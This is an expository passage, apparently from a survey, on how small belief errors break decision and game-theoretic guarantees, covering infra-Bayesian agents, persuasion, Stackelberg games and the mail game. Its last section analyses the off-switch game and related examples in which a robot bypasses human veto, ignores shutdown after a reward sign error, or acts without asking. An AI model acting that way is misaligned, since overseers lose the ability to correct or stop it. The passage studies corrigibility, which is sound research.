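If rewards are never negative and can be 0, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise the choice can depend on the interpretation. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a ½ chance of ending the interaction before it pays. A reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always taking action 2 is worth

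2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the unknown steps add another 2/3. This raises the value of action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice. Negative rewards cause a different problem under the first interpretation by making death attractive.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to death. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

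### Infra-Bayesian beliefs and updating

AIXI's hypotheses are computable in a broad sense, but AIXI itself is not, so a world containing another AIXI can fall outside its hypothesis set. Any agent has a similar problem if its environment contains other agents as complex as itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't have to describe the environment completely. It might specify only that every second observation is 0 and leave the others unconstrained. If this constraint holds, the hypothesis's worst-case value for a policy is a valid lower bound on what the policy achieves.

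A credal set can express such a hypothesis, but conditioning each of its members can make an agent abandon a good plan. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which is negative. Together these value a payoff f between 0 and 1 at

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of these scaled measures with offsets, subject to some technical conditions. Its value for f is the lowest value that any member gives, and the agent chooses its policy by maximin. Kosoy and Appel normalise the set so that a sure payoff of 0 has value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1.

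When the agent observes an event L, each member keeps only the part of its measure on L. The expected payoff of the agent's plan on the branches where L fails moves into the offset. If g is that payoff, the update is

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + λ E_μ[g × 1(L fails)]),

where 1(L fails) is 1 if L fails and 0 otherwise.

The earlier example shows why this helps. The agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the second of two linked coin tosses lands heads. Suppose it plans to bet, and let q be the probability that both tosses land heads, which can be anywhere from 0 to ½. After the first toss lands heads, the bet contributes q on the remaining branch. The offset is ½ − q, which is what the bet would have earned after tails, so the total is ½ for every q. Switching to the sure payment contributes ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 plus the same offset, which can be as low as 0. The worst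 case for switching is therefore 0.2, so the agent keeps its plan.

The update then subtracts any value that the agent is guaranteed whatever happens on L, and divides by

P = E̲(1 on L, g elsewhere) − E̲(0 on L, g elsewhere).

P is how much the plan's worst-case value rises when the payoff on L changes from worst to best. It depends on g as well as on the probability of L. For an ordinary credal set, if g is 0, P is the lower probability of L and the update is the geometric rule. If g is 1, P is the upper probability and the update is Dempster's rule. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the payoffs of its actual plan, which usually lie between 0 and 1.

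Dividing by P can magnify small differences. If the values two infradistributions assign to each payoff differ by at most δ, their updated values differ by at most 2δ/P, a bound that becomes useless as P approaches 0. At P = 0, the update is undefined because the agent's actions on this branch don't affect the plan's worst case. Unlike the alpha-cut rule, which discards distributions that the evidence nearly refutes, this update keeps them at a small scale.

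The division does not affect the choice under a single hypothesis, since it rescales the values of all actions equally. When the prior covers several hypotheses, the update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its P, as Bayes' rule multiplies by the probability of the evidence. If two hypotheses start with equal weights, and the first has P = 0 while the second has P = 10⁻⁹, the second has all the weight after the update. If a small revision raises the first hypothesis's P to 10⁻⁶, that hypothesis gets 99.9% of the weight instead and can reverse the choice. The reversal lowers the plan's original value by at most about 10⁻⁶ but, as with other plans made in advance, that hardly limits how bad the action on this branch can be.

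### Where the theory requires continuity

Kosoy and Appel compare measures using weak convergence, so environments that first differ very late count as close. An agent that cannot represent its environment exactly is unlikely to find a hypothesis that matches the environment forever. It is more likely to find hypotheses that stay accurate for longer and longer, which is enough if it discounts the future. Weak convergence also makes the set of probability distributions over histories compact, which many of the theory's proofs require.

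This choice restricts the payoffs and events the theory can handle. Payoffs must be continuous, so very late events can have only a small effect on them. The agent can update on an event only if the function that is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere is continuous. A finite history of discrete observations meets this condition, but the event "the agent never leaves" does not. Kosoy and Appel also allow updates on graded evidence, where the likelihood of the observation varies continuously with the state.

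Some environments respond to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. The theory represents such environments with a belief function, which assigns each policy a set of scaled measures with offsets. Kosoy and Appel also require this function to be continuous in Hausdorff distance, after removing unimportant members with very large scales or offsets from these sets, so two policies that first differ at a very late step must have close belief sets.

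In a repeated Newcomb problem, the condition allows a predictor that fills the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box for the next 100 rounds. It excludes a predictor that requires the agent to take only that box forever, because a change of policy in the distant future could then leave the box empty today.

Kosoy and Appel need the condition to prove that an optimal policy exists. Suppose a predictor pays the agent 1 − 1/n today if the agent will first take both boxes in round n, and nothing if it never will. Waiting until a later round always raises the payment, but waiting forever reduces it to zero, so no policy is optimal.

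### The Nirvana reward

Learning algorithms are easier to develop if the environment does not depend directly on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace an environment containing a predictor with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it receives an artificial reward called Nirvana. When this reward is large enough, the worst case is always an environment in which the prediction is correct.

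Appel tests this on Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay 100 dollars on arrival. The prediction is wrong 1% of the time. Surviving without paying has utility 0.5, surviving and paying has 0.4, and dying has 0. If the Nirvana reward is N, the expected utilities are:

| Policy | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal |
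|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01N |
| Refuse | 0.99N | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

With N = 100, the worst cases are 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, which are the correct values. With N = 1, they are 0.01 and 0.005. The agent still pays, but the decision gap shrinks from 0.391 to 0.005. A guaranteed bonus of 0.006 for refusing would then reverse the choice, although paying would still be far better. N must be at least 39.6 for both values to be correct.

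A more accurate predictor requires a larger N. If the error rate is e, the worst-case value of paying is the smaller of 0.4(1 − e) and eN, so for any finite N it falls to 0 as e approaches 0. An infinite N gives the correct value for every positive e, but the value jumps to 0 at e = 0, because a hitchhiker who a perfect predictor predicts will refuse to pay never reaches town and so can't contradict the prediction. Kosoy and Appel fix this discontinuity by adding events that are possible but have infinitesimal probability.

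They also study a Nirvana reward of 1 at every step forever, which makes the mathematics cleaner and fits learning theory better. With this reward, the translation preserves values only if a misprediction either has a small effect or gives the agent a comparably large chance of contradicting it before discounting makes the reward negligible.

### What the regret bounds require

Kosoy and Appel call a set of hypotheses learnable if some family of policies has regret that approaches 0 under every hypothesis in the set as the discount factor approaches 1. They prove that if a set is learnable, the optimal policies for any prior that gives each of its hypotheses positive weight also have this property. The exact weights therefore do not matter in the limit, unlike for AIXI.

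The set of all computable environments is not learnable. In one environment, action A can lead to maximum reward forever and action B to minimum reward forever, while another environment reverses the two. The agent cannot find out which environment it is in without risking minimum reward forever. A learnable set must exclude such traps, or at least exclude pairs of environments with opposite traps.

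To learn at a guaranteed speed, an agent needs a more specific structure. Kosoy studied this for imprecise bandits, now also called robust bandits. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a learner repeatedly picks an option, or arm, and the true hypothesis gives a credal set of outcome distributions for that arm. An adversary picks any distribution in the set, possibly a different one each round. The learner's regret after T rounds is

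R_T = T V* − E[total reward],

where V* is the highest worst-case value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The learner does not have to work out what the adversary will do, only to earn as much as the true hypothesis guarantees.

In their linear version, the possible outcomes form a ball, and each hypothesis places linear constraints on the average outcome. The solutions form a line, plane or similar flat space that must cut through the ball at an angle rather than just touch it, a condition Kosoy calls transversality. Formally, the distance from any solution outside the ball to the ball must be at least S times its distance to the nearest solution inside it, for some fixed S between 0 and 1.

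For example, suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, a hypothesis confines the average outcome to a horizontal line at height c, and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. The worst-case reward is −√(1 − c²). At c = 0.6, S can be as large as 0.8, and an error of 0.0001 in c changes the worst-case reward by less than 0.0001. At c = 1, the line only touches the disc, so no positive S works. Lowering c to 0.9999 changes the worst-case reward from 0 to about −0.014, which is about 140 times the error in c.

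Under transversality, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T in general. The bound also grows polynomially with the number of dimensions, the range of rewards and 1/S, so it can be very weak when hypotheses are nearly tangent.

The algorithm records which combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen, infers constraints from them, and picks the arm that looks best under those constraints. It revises the record when outcomes depart far enough from it, which happens only about log T times. It may never discover the full constraints, because the adversary may never use some of the outcomes they allow, but those outcomes matter only if they occur.

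The tractable case is narrow. If the outcomes form a simplex (a generalised triangle) instead of a ball, finding the best arm is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the arms form a general polytope or the constraints depend on the hypothesis in a slightly more complicated way.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which handles stateless problems with finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the extreme points of its infradistribution, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new extreme points. As a check, they gave it a single measure in four two-armed bandit problems, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

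Aryal and colleagues test worst-case reasoning with a choice between two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Bayesian agents that are certain of one pair of probabilities may pick the first arm and get only 0.3. However, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior also leads to the second arm, so the test shows only the danger of a badly chosen prior.

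In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can hold 10 and the transparent box holds 1. With a predictor of accuracy α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α, while taking both is worth 11 − 10α. As α rises, the agent correctly switches from taking both boxes to taking one at α = 0.55, where both choices are worth 5.5. This confirms that the agent can plan around a predictor, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn to do so, since they gave it the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs.

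The most informative test has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers safe and risky worlds without weighting them. The Bayesian agents in the following table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward:

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
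|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior suffers, but it does no better than a Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means 99 wrong choices. The agent keeps making them because no amount of safe experience removes the risky hypothesis from its worst case, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

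A Bayesian could also be cautious without being certain of danger. The regret figures imply that pulling the trapped arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average. A Bayesian who knew which arm gave higher rewards would therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever the probability of a risky world exceeded 0.04. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 0.01 and 0.99, so their results do not show how infra-Bayesian agents compare with Bayesians who have moderate doubts.

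## Small doubts about what other agents believe or want

A decision-maker that switches between two nearly tied actions loses almost nothing by its own utilities, but another agent affected by the choice may value the actions very differently and lose a great deal. A tiny error about the decision-maker's preferences is enough to make that agent fail to predict the switch. The off-switch game models one such decision-maker, an overseer who may shut a machine down, and a recruiter is a simpler example.

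### A candidate and a recruiter

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study Bayesian persuasion, a model in which a sender commits in advance to how the evidence will depend on the truth, and a receiver sees the evidence, updates and acts. In their example, a job candidate is qualified with probability ½ and influences the evidence by choosing who writes the references. The utilities are:

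| | Reject | Short contract | Long contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, if the candidate is unqualified | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Recruiter, if the candidate is qualified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Candidate | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

Let μ be the recruiter's probability that the candidate is qualified. A long contract is worth 0.43(1 − μ) less to the recruiter than a short one, so it is a best choice only at μ = 1, where the two contracts tie. If the references reveal the truth and the recruiter breaks the tie in the candidate's favour, the candidate gets a long contract half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5.

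If a long contract with a qualified candidate is worth slightly less than 0.84 to the recruiter, say 0.8399, the recruiter never offers one, whatever the evidence. The candidate can then only aim for a short contract, which the recruiter prefers to rejection when μ is at least 0.75. The candidate's best policy is to get good references whenever qualified and one time in three when unqualified. Good references then arrive with probability 2/3 and raise μ to exactly 0.75, so the candidate's expected utility is about 0.067. If the long contract is worth slightly more than 0.84, the candidate's best expected utility stays close to 0.5. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, in general, a small change in the receiver's utilities can suddenly lower what the sender can achieve but cannot suddenly raise it.

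A candidate who knows the recruiter's utility only to within some small error can therefore guarantee no more than 0.067. A candidate who follows maximin aims for the short contract, and gives up more than 0.43 if the recruiter would have offered a long one. A candidate who reveals the truth gives up at most about 0.017, so a candidate who minimises the largest regret avoids the maximin policy. But if the recruiter slightly dislikes long contracts, no policy gets the candidate more than 0.067.

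### Four kinds of robustness that coincide

Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the following properties of a persuasion problem hold together or fail together:

- Continuity: the sender's best achievable payoff varies continuously with the receiver's utilities.
- Maximin robustness: a sender who knows the receiver's utilities only approximately, and uses maximin, gets nearly the payoff that the exact model predicts.
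- Regret robustness: the same is true of a sender who uses minimax regret.
- Robustness to tie-breaking: the sender can get arbitrarily close to the predicted payoff even if the receiver breaks every tie against the sender.

They hold exactly when the sender has an optimal policy that leads the receiver only to "non-critical" beliefs. A belief is non-critical if the receiver has a best action there that gives the sender the predicted payoff and meets two conditions. First, the beliefs at which this action is best must form a region of full dimension, which with two states means an interval rather than a single point. Second, the sender must be indifferent, at that belief, between this action and any other that gives the receiver the same utility in every state. The long contract fails the first condition because it is best only at μ = 1.

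The proof that this condition suffices moves each belief slightly into the interior of its region, where the receiver's preference is strict and survives small errors. Suppose a long contract with a qualified candidate is worth 0.90 to the recruiter. The long contract is then the recruiter's best choice when the belief μ is at least 0.878, and a candidate who aims for exactly that belief expects 0.570. If the true value is 0.89, the recruiter offers only a short contract at that belief, and the candidate gets 0.057. Aiming for 0.896 instead yields 0.558 whether the true value is 0.90 or 0.89. The achievable payoff is robust here, but the policy that is optimal in the exact model is not, because it leaves the recruiter indifferent between the two contracts.

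*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives an example that fails the second test. A judge can acquit a defendant, impose a life sentence or impose the death penalty, and is indifferent between the two sentences. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from the death penalty. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.25. Under the prosecutor's best policy, the judge assigns guilt a probability of 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. This policy is worth 0.5 to the prosecutor if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour and −0.5 if the judge breaks them the other way, in which case revealing nothing would be better.

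Such ties are rare in one sense. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that in finite problems the sender's payoff does not depend on tie-breaking, except on a measure-zero set of receiver utilities. The other three properties also hold outside that set, by the equivalence theorem. The result extends to a sender who might secretly tamper with the evidence. As the probability of tampering goes to zero, the sender's lowest equilibrium payoff approaches what the sender can secure when the receiver breaks ties against the sender.

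Gradwohl and colleagues add two caveats. First, no single error is small enough for every problem. A recruiter who values the long contract at 0.841 satisfies the condition, but an error of 0.002 brings back the collapse. Second, utilities are not drawn at random. An official whose superiors punish wrongful approvals but overlook wrongful delays will approve an application only when certain, just as the recruiter offers a long contract only when certain. A compromise can create the same problem. Someone who must give a prize to one of two people, and thinks each equally likely to deserve it, is indifferent between choosing either person and tossing a coin. At any other belief, tossing a coin is worse than choosing the likelier person, so a slight dislike of coin tosses rules them out at every belief.

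### Leaders and followers

Persuasion is a kind of leader-follower problem, or Stackelberg game, in which the leader may commit to a random strategy. The standard solution assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the follower may choose any action within δ of the best, and that the leader prepares for the worst of these.

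Their guarantee depends on the inducibility gap Δ. This is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has some strategy that makes that action better for the follower than all others by at least Δ. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, preparing for such a follower costs the leader at most

δ/Δ.

The leader achieves this by playing the standard strategy with probability 1 − δ/Δ and otherwise playing the strategy that most strongly favours the desired response. The follower then prefers that response by at least δ. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the leader plays the second strategy 5% of the time and loses at most 0.05. When Δ = 0, the leader's payoff can drop by a fixed amount no matter how small δ is. Even approximating the best robust strategy is NP-hard.

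A leader who assumes the follower will break ties in the leader's favour may be counting on a response that no nearby commitment would produce. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives an example in which the follower mixes two actions evenly at the leader's best commitment, but at every other commitment its unique best response is just one of those actions. A leader who instead assumes the follower will break ties against the leader may have no optimal strategy, as in the earlier leader-follower example. With several followers, the leader must also predict which equilibrium they will reach, and *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) notes that their set of equilibria is very sensitive to the leader's action.

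### The electronic mail game

Agents who need to coordinate must form beliefs about each other's beliefs, as well as about what the others want. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that if this sequence stops at any finite level, however high, agents can act differently than they would under common knowledge.

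Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, present a version with two players who each decide whether to attack. Attacking together gives each player θ, attacking alone gives θ − 1, and staying out gives 0. A player who expects the other to attack with probability q therefore values attacking at

θ − 1 + q.

If θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, attacking is worthwhile when q is at least 0.6. Both players attacking is a Nash equilibrium (each player's action is a best reply to the other's), and so is both staying out.

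Now suppose θ is 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 observes it. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message fails to arrive with probability ½, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only their own computer's count. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. If θ = −0.4, player 1 stays out, because attacking loses at least 0.4.
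2. If player 2 receives nothing, either θ is −0.4 (prior probability ½) or the first message failed (¼). Player 2 therefore gives probability 2/3 to θ = −0.4. Attacking is worth at most (2/3)(−1.4) + (1/3)(0.4) = −0.8, so player 2 stays out.
3. If θ = 0.4 but player 1 receives no answer, either the first message failed (¼) or the answer did (1/8). With probability 2/3, player 2 received nothing and stays out. Attacking is worth at most 1/3 − 0.6, or about −0.27, so player 1 stays out.
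4. If player 2 receives one message and no more, the answer failed with probability 2/3, which puts player 1 in the position of step 3. Player 2 stays out.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. Two players whose computers have exchanged a thousand messages both know that θ is 0.4, and each knows that the other knows it, through about a thousand levels, yet neither attacks. Making the messages more reliable does not help. If each message fails with probability ε, a player who gets no answer assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to the possibility that their own last message failed, and this is above ½ however small ε is.

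Weinstein and Yildiz also consider a version of the game in which the alternative to θ = 0.4 is 1.2 instead of −0.4. Player 1 attacks when θ is 1.2, whatever player 2 does. A player at any later stage expects the other to attack with probability at least 2/3, so everyone attacks. Near-common knowledge that θ = 0.4 can therefore lead to either action, depending on which alternative value both players have ruled out.

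### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this to any game with finitely many players and actions. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are not a best reply to any belief about the actions that remain. A player's type is the full sequence of their beliefs about payoffs, about others' beliefs about payoffs, and so on. Two types are close if their beliefs are close, in the sense of weak convergence, at every level up to some high level.

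By the structure theorem, if an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite model, there are types arbitrarily close to that one for which it is the only rationalizable action, and it remains the only one under sufficiently small further changes. A small change can remove rationalizable actions but cannot add any, which is also true of a single agent's best actions. Unlike in the single-agent case, however, each rationalizable action can be made the only one by some small change. The theorem assumes that, for every action, some possible payoffs make it strictly best whatever the other agents do.

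The proof starts with an action that is the unique best reply to some belief about payoffs and the opponent's action. It then replaces each opponent the player imagines with one who is certain that the predicted action is strictly best. This leaves the player's belief about payoffs unchanged but rules out any other belief about the opponent's action, so only one action survives. Repeating this step moves the change to higher and higher levels of belief.

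Game theorists often use stricter criteria than rationalizability to select one outcome among many. The theorem implies that no such selection is reliable if an analyst knows players' beliefs only up to some finite level, because a different outcome would be the only rationalizable one for a nearby type. Penta (2013) replies that the theorem's assumption about payoffs amounts to giving up all common knowledge of them, which is unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

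### Common p-belief and the equilibria that survive

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a stronger notion of near-common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the mail game, θ = 0.4 never becomes common p-belief for any p above 1/3. If no message arrives, player 2 gives θ = 0.4 a probability of only 1/3, and at every later stage a player gives probability 2/3 to the other being one stage behind.

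A slightly unreliable public announcement can support a coordinated attack where a thousand private confirmations cannot. Suppose someone announces over a loudspeaker that θ is 0.4, and each player independently hears it with probability 0.99. Anyone who hears it assigns probability 0.99 to the other player having heard it too. Since that probability is above 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who hears the announcement attacks, and attacking is worth at least 0.39 to them.

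Kajii and Morris (2020) explain the general rule in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs*, a survey written in 1997. A combination of actions is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player gives probability at least p to the others playing theirs. If the players' payoffs are common p-belief, a p-dominant combination remains an equilibrium for them. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player has only one best reply, is p-dominant for some p below 1. It therefore survives if, for every p below 1, the probability that payoffs are common p-belief approaches 1.

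A change to the prior that is small in total variation can still change what every player does. In the survey's variant of the mail game, action A gives a payoff of 1 if both players choose it and −2 to a player who chooses it alone, while B always gives 0. Players exchange messages that each fail with probability 0.1. If these payoffs always apply, there is an equilibrium in which both players always choose A. Now suppose player 1 is certain to choose B after receiving exactly 50 messages, which happens with probability of about 0.000006. A player 2 who has received 49 or 50 messages believes this has happened with probability at least 0.47. B is the best reply when the other player chooses B with probability above 1/3, so player 2 also chooses B. That makes B the best reply for player 1 after 49 or 51 messages. The same reasoning then applies to each higher and lower number of messages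 in turn, so both players choose B however many messages they have received, even if they have received none.

In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) ask which equilibria survive every change of this sort. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. One sufficient condition is that the equilibrium is p-dominant with values of p, one for each player, that sum to at most 1. In the attack game with θ = 0.4, staying out is a best reply if the other player stays out with probability at least 0.4. The sum is 0.8, so staying out is robust. The sum for attacking is 1.2, and attacking is not robust. Almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium, but some larger games have none, even when their only Nash equilibrium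 is strict.

### Real agents or the wrong measure of closeness

The mail game assumes that players reason through many steps. Weinstein and Yildiz note that two types that agree on their first k levels of belief have the same actions left after k rounds of elimination. So if both players stop reasoning after ten rounds, a thousand messages work as well as common knowledge, and both can attack. The jump occurs only if players carry out every round of elimination and expect each other to do so. Most people don't behave this way, but software that computes exact equilibria would.

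The jumps also occur without contrived message systems. In an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, each player observes θ with a little private noise. A player at the switching point thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it, so q is ½ and the expected payoff from attacking is θ − ½. Under mild conditions, each player therefore attacks when their reading is above ½ and stays out when it is below, however small the noise. Without noise, every θ between 0 and 1 has an equilibrium where both players attack and another where both stay out.

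Whether two situations count as close should depend on what someone can check. Weinstein and Yildiz defend their measure by arguing that an outside observer can learn only finitely many levels of belief. They accept that the stricter test of Kajii and Morris suits cases where the analyst knows the process that generates the players' information. Other researchers define types as close when they behave alike. This restores continuity by definition and shows how precisely an observer would need to know the players' beliefs, but it does not make those beliefs easier to observe.

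Whether the jump occurs also depends on the kind of game. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) measures closeness by how much a change in information can alter the value of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By this measure, the information in the mail game converges to common knowledge, and the jump arises instead in games where players need to coordinate.

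An analyst can also make a weaker prediction by naming a set of equilibria instead of a single one. Morris and Ui (2020), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, consider an analyst who knows the players' beliefs approximately but not how their information is correlated. They ask for a set of equilibria such that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. If a designer finds every member of such a set acceptable, the designer does not need to know which one the agents will play.

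## How a small belief error breaks a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an artificial agent usually depends on premises about the agent's beliefs, its choice rule and the world it acts in. For example, if an agent maximises expected utility and thinks its human overseer errs 0.9% of the time, it will let the overseer veto its actions, and the overseer will stop most of the harmful ones. Any of these premises can be slightly wrong.

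Some safety guarantees hold only at one exact belief, while others hold for every belief within some distance r of the stated one. Designers can't set an agent's beliefs exactly, so they need the second kind, and they need to know which measure of distance it uses.

Guarantees also differ in what they promise. One may limit the expected utility an agent loses, while another limits how often it does something unsafe. To get from the first to the second, we need a margin. Suppose every unsafe action is worse than the safe one by at least m in expected utility. An agent that acts unsafely with probability x then loses at least xm, so if its total loss is at most L,

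x ≤ L/m.

With L = 0.001 and m = 0.1, the agent acts unsafely at most 1% of the time. With m = 0.001, the bound is 100%, so the agent could act unsafely every time.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human veto it. If the human vetoes exactly the harmful actions, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful, because the human's decision gives the robot information and waiting for it loses no utility.

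Real humans make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 0.98, and deferring is worth

0.99(1 − e) − 0.01e = 0.99 − e.

The robot therefore defers if it believes e is below 1%. The last column of this table assumes that the true error rate is 0.9%:

| Believed error rate | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Choice | Actual probability of harm |
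|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.98 | 0.981 | Defer | 0.00009 |
| 1.1% | 0.98 | 0.979 | Act | 0.01 |

By the robot's own utilities, the mistaken belief lowers expected utility by only 0.001. But the human loses the veto completely, and harm becomes about 110 times as likely. If the harm's true utility is −100, acting instead of deferring lowers expected utility by about 0.98.

More generally, if the action is harmful with probability h, acting is worth 1 − 2h and deferring is worth 1 − h − e. The robot therefore prefers to defer exactly when e is less than h, which means it considers the human more reliable than its own judgement. If the human is perfect, the robot still defers as long as its estimate of e is off by less than h. But h can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed margin of error is safe for every belief the robot might hold. When h is zero, the robot is certain its action is good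 and will bypass any human it thinks might make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs less often when more is at stake, and approves an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override),

where π′ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U, and an override is a human decision against the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours deferring, and unhelpful overrides count against it. In the example with two outcomes, the robot's choice switches at β ≈ 0.218.

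Sometimes the robot should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it would defer more but be less useful.

The kind of human error also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows separate error rates for good and bad actions. In the example, a human loses the veto more easily by being too cautious than by being careless. A human who never vetoes a good action but misses half of the harmful ones keeps the veto, because deferring is still worth 0.005 more than acting. But wrongly vetoing 1.1% of the good actions is enough to lose it, even if the human catches every harmful one.

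### Errors in the reward and private information

In these examples, the robot is right about which utilities the human might have. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when it isn't. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, even if told to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the error occurs and θ is 1, in which case the risky action is worth −50. This contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, and the expected value is negative whatever instructions the human gives.

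The sign error is large, since the two reward functions differ by 104 when θ is 1, but the designers may assign such an error only a small probability. The faulty system assigns it zero probability, so it learns nothing from the shutdown instruction.

Hard-coding the system to obey shutdown instructions raises the best achievable expected value to 0.9, unless the system can avoid the state in which the human can give them. Carey then considers compensating the system for shutdown with as much reward as it would have expected from continuing. The faulty system allows the shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its expected reward. But if avoiding the button would slightly increase that reward, perhaps because the system can reuse the button's hardware, it does so and the loss is again 50. The compensation makes shutdown and continuing equal in expected reward, so an arbitrarily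 small difference determines whether the guarantee holds. Carey prefers shutdown commands that rely on one small verified module, because these tolerate errors in everything the module does not use.

A correct reward does not guarantee safety if the human and the robot know different things. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 to the robot's operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator believes the probability of a collapse is 0.30, which makes the expected value +49, so the operator would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking reduces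 the payoff by 100, so the robot continues without asking and the shelf collapses.

The operator would intervene if they put the probability of a collapse above about 0.34. At 0.33 the robot causes the accident, and at 0.35 it asks and the operator stops it. Near the threshold, the operator expects to lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly. But the robot knows that the shelf is unsound, and in that case this operator loses 840 on average if the robot takes the item.

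If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it sees a hazard, the operator's prior no longer matters, and asking is worthwhile whenever the robot sees more than a 12% chance that the operator is someone who would want to stop it. This repair depends on that shared understanding. Tong shows that the operator can also acquire it over repeated rounds, by watching outcomes and seeing when the robot asks, but that may be too late to prevent the first accident.

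### Uncertainty and strict priorities

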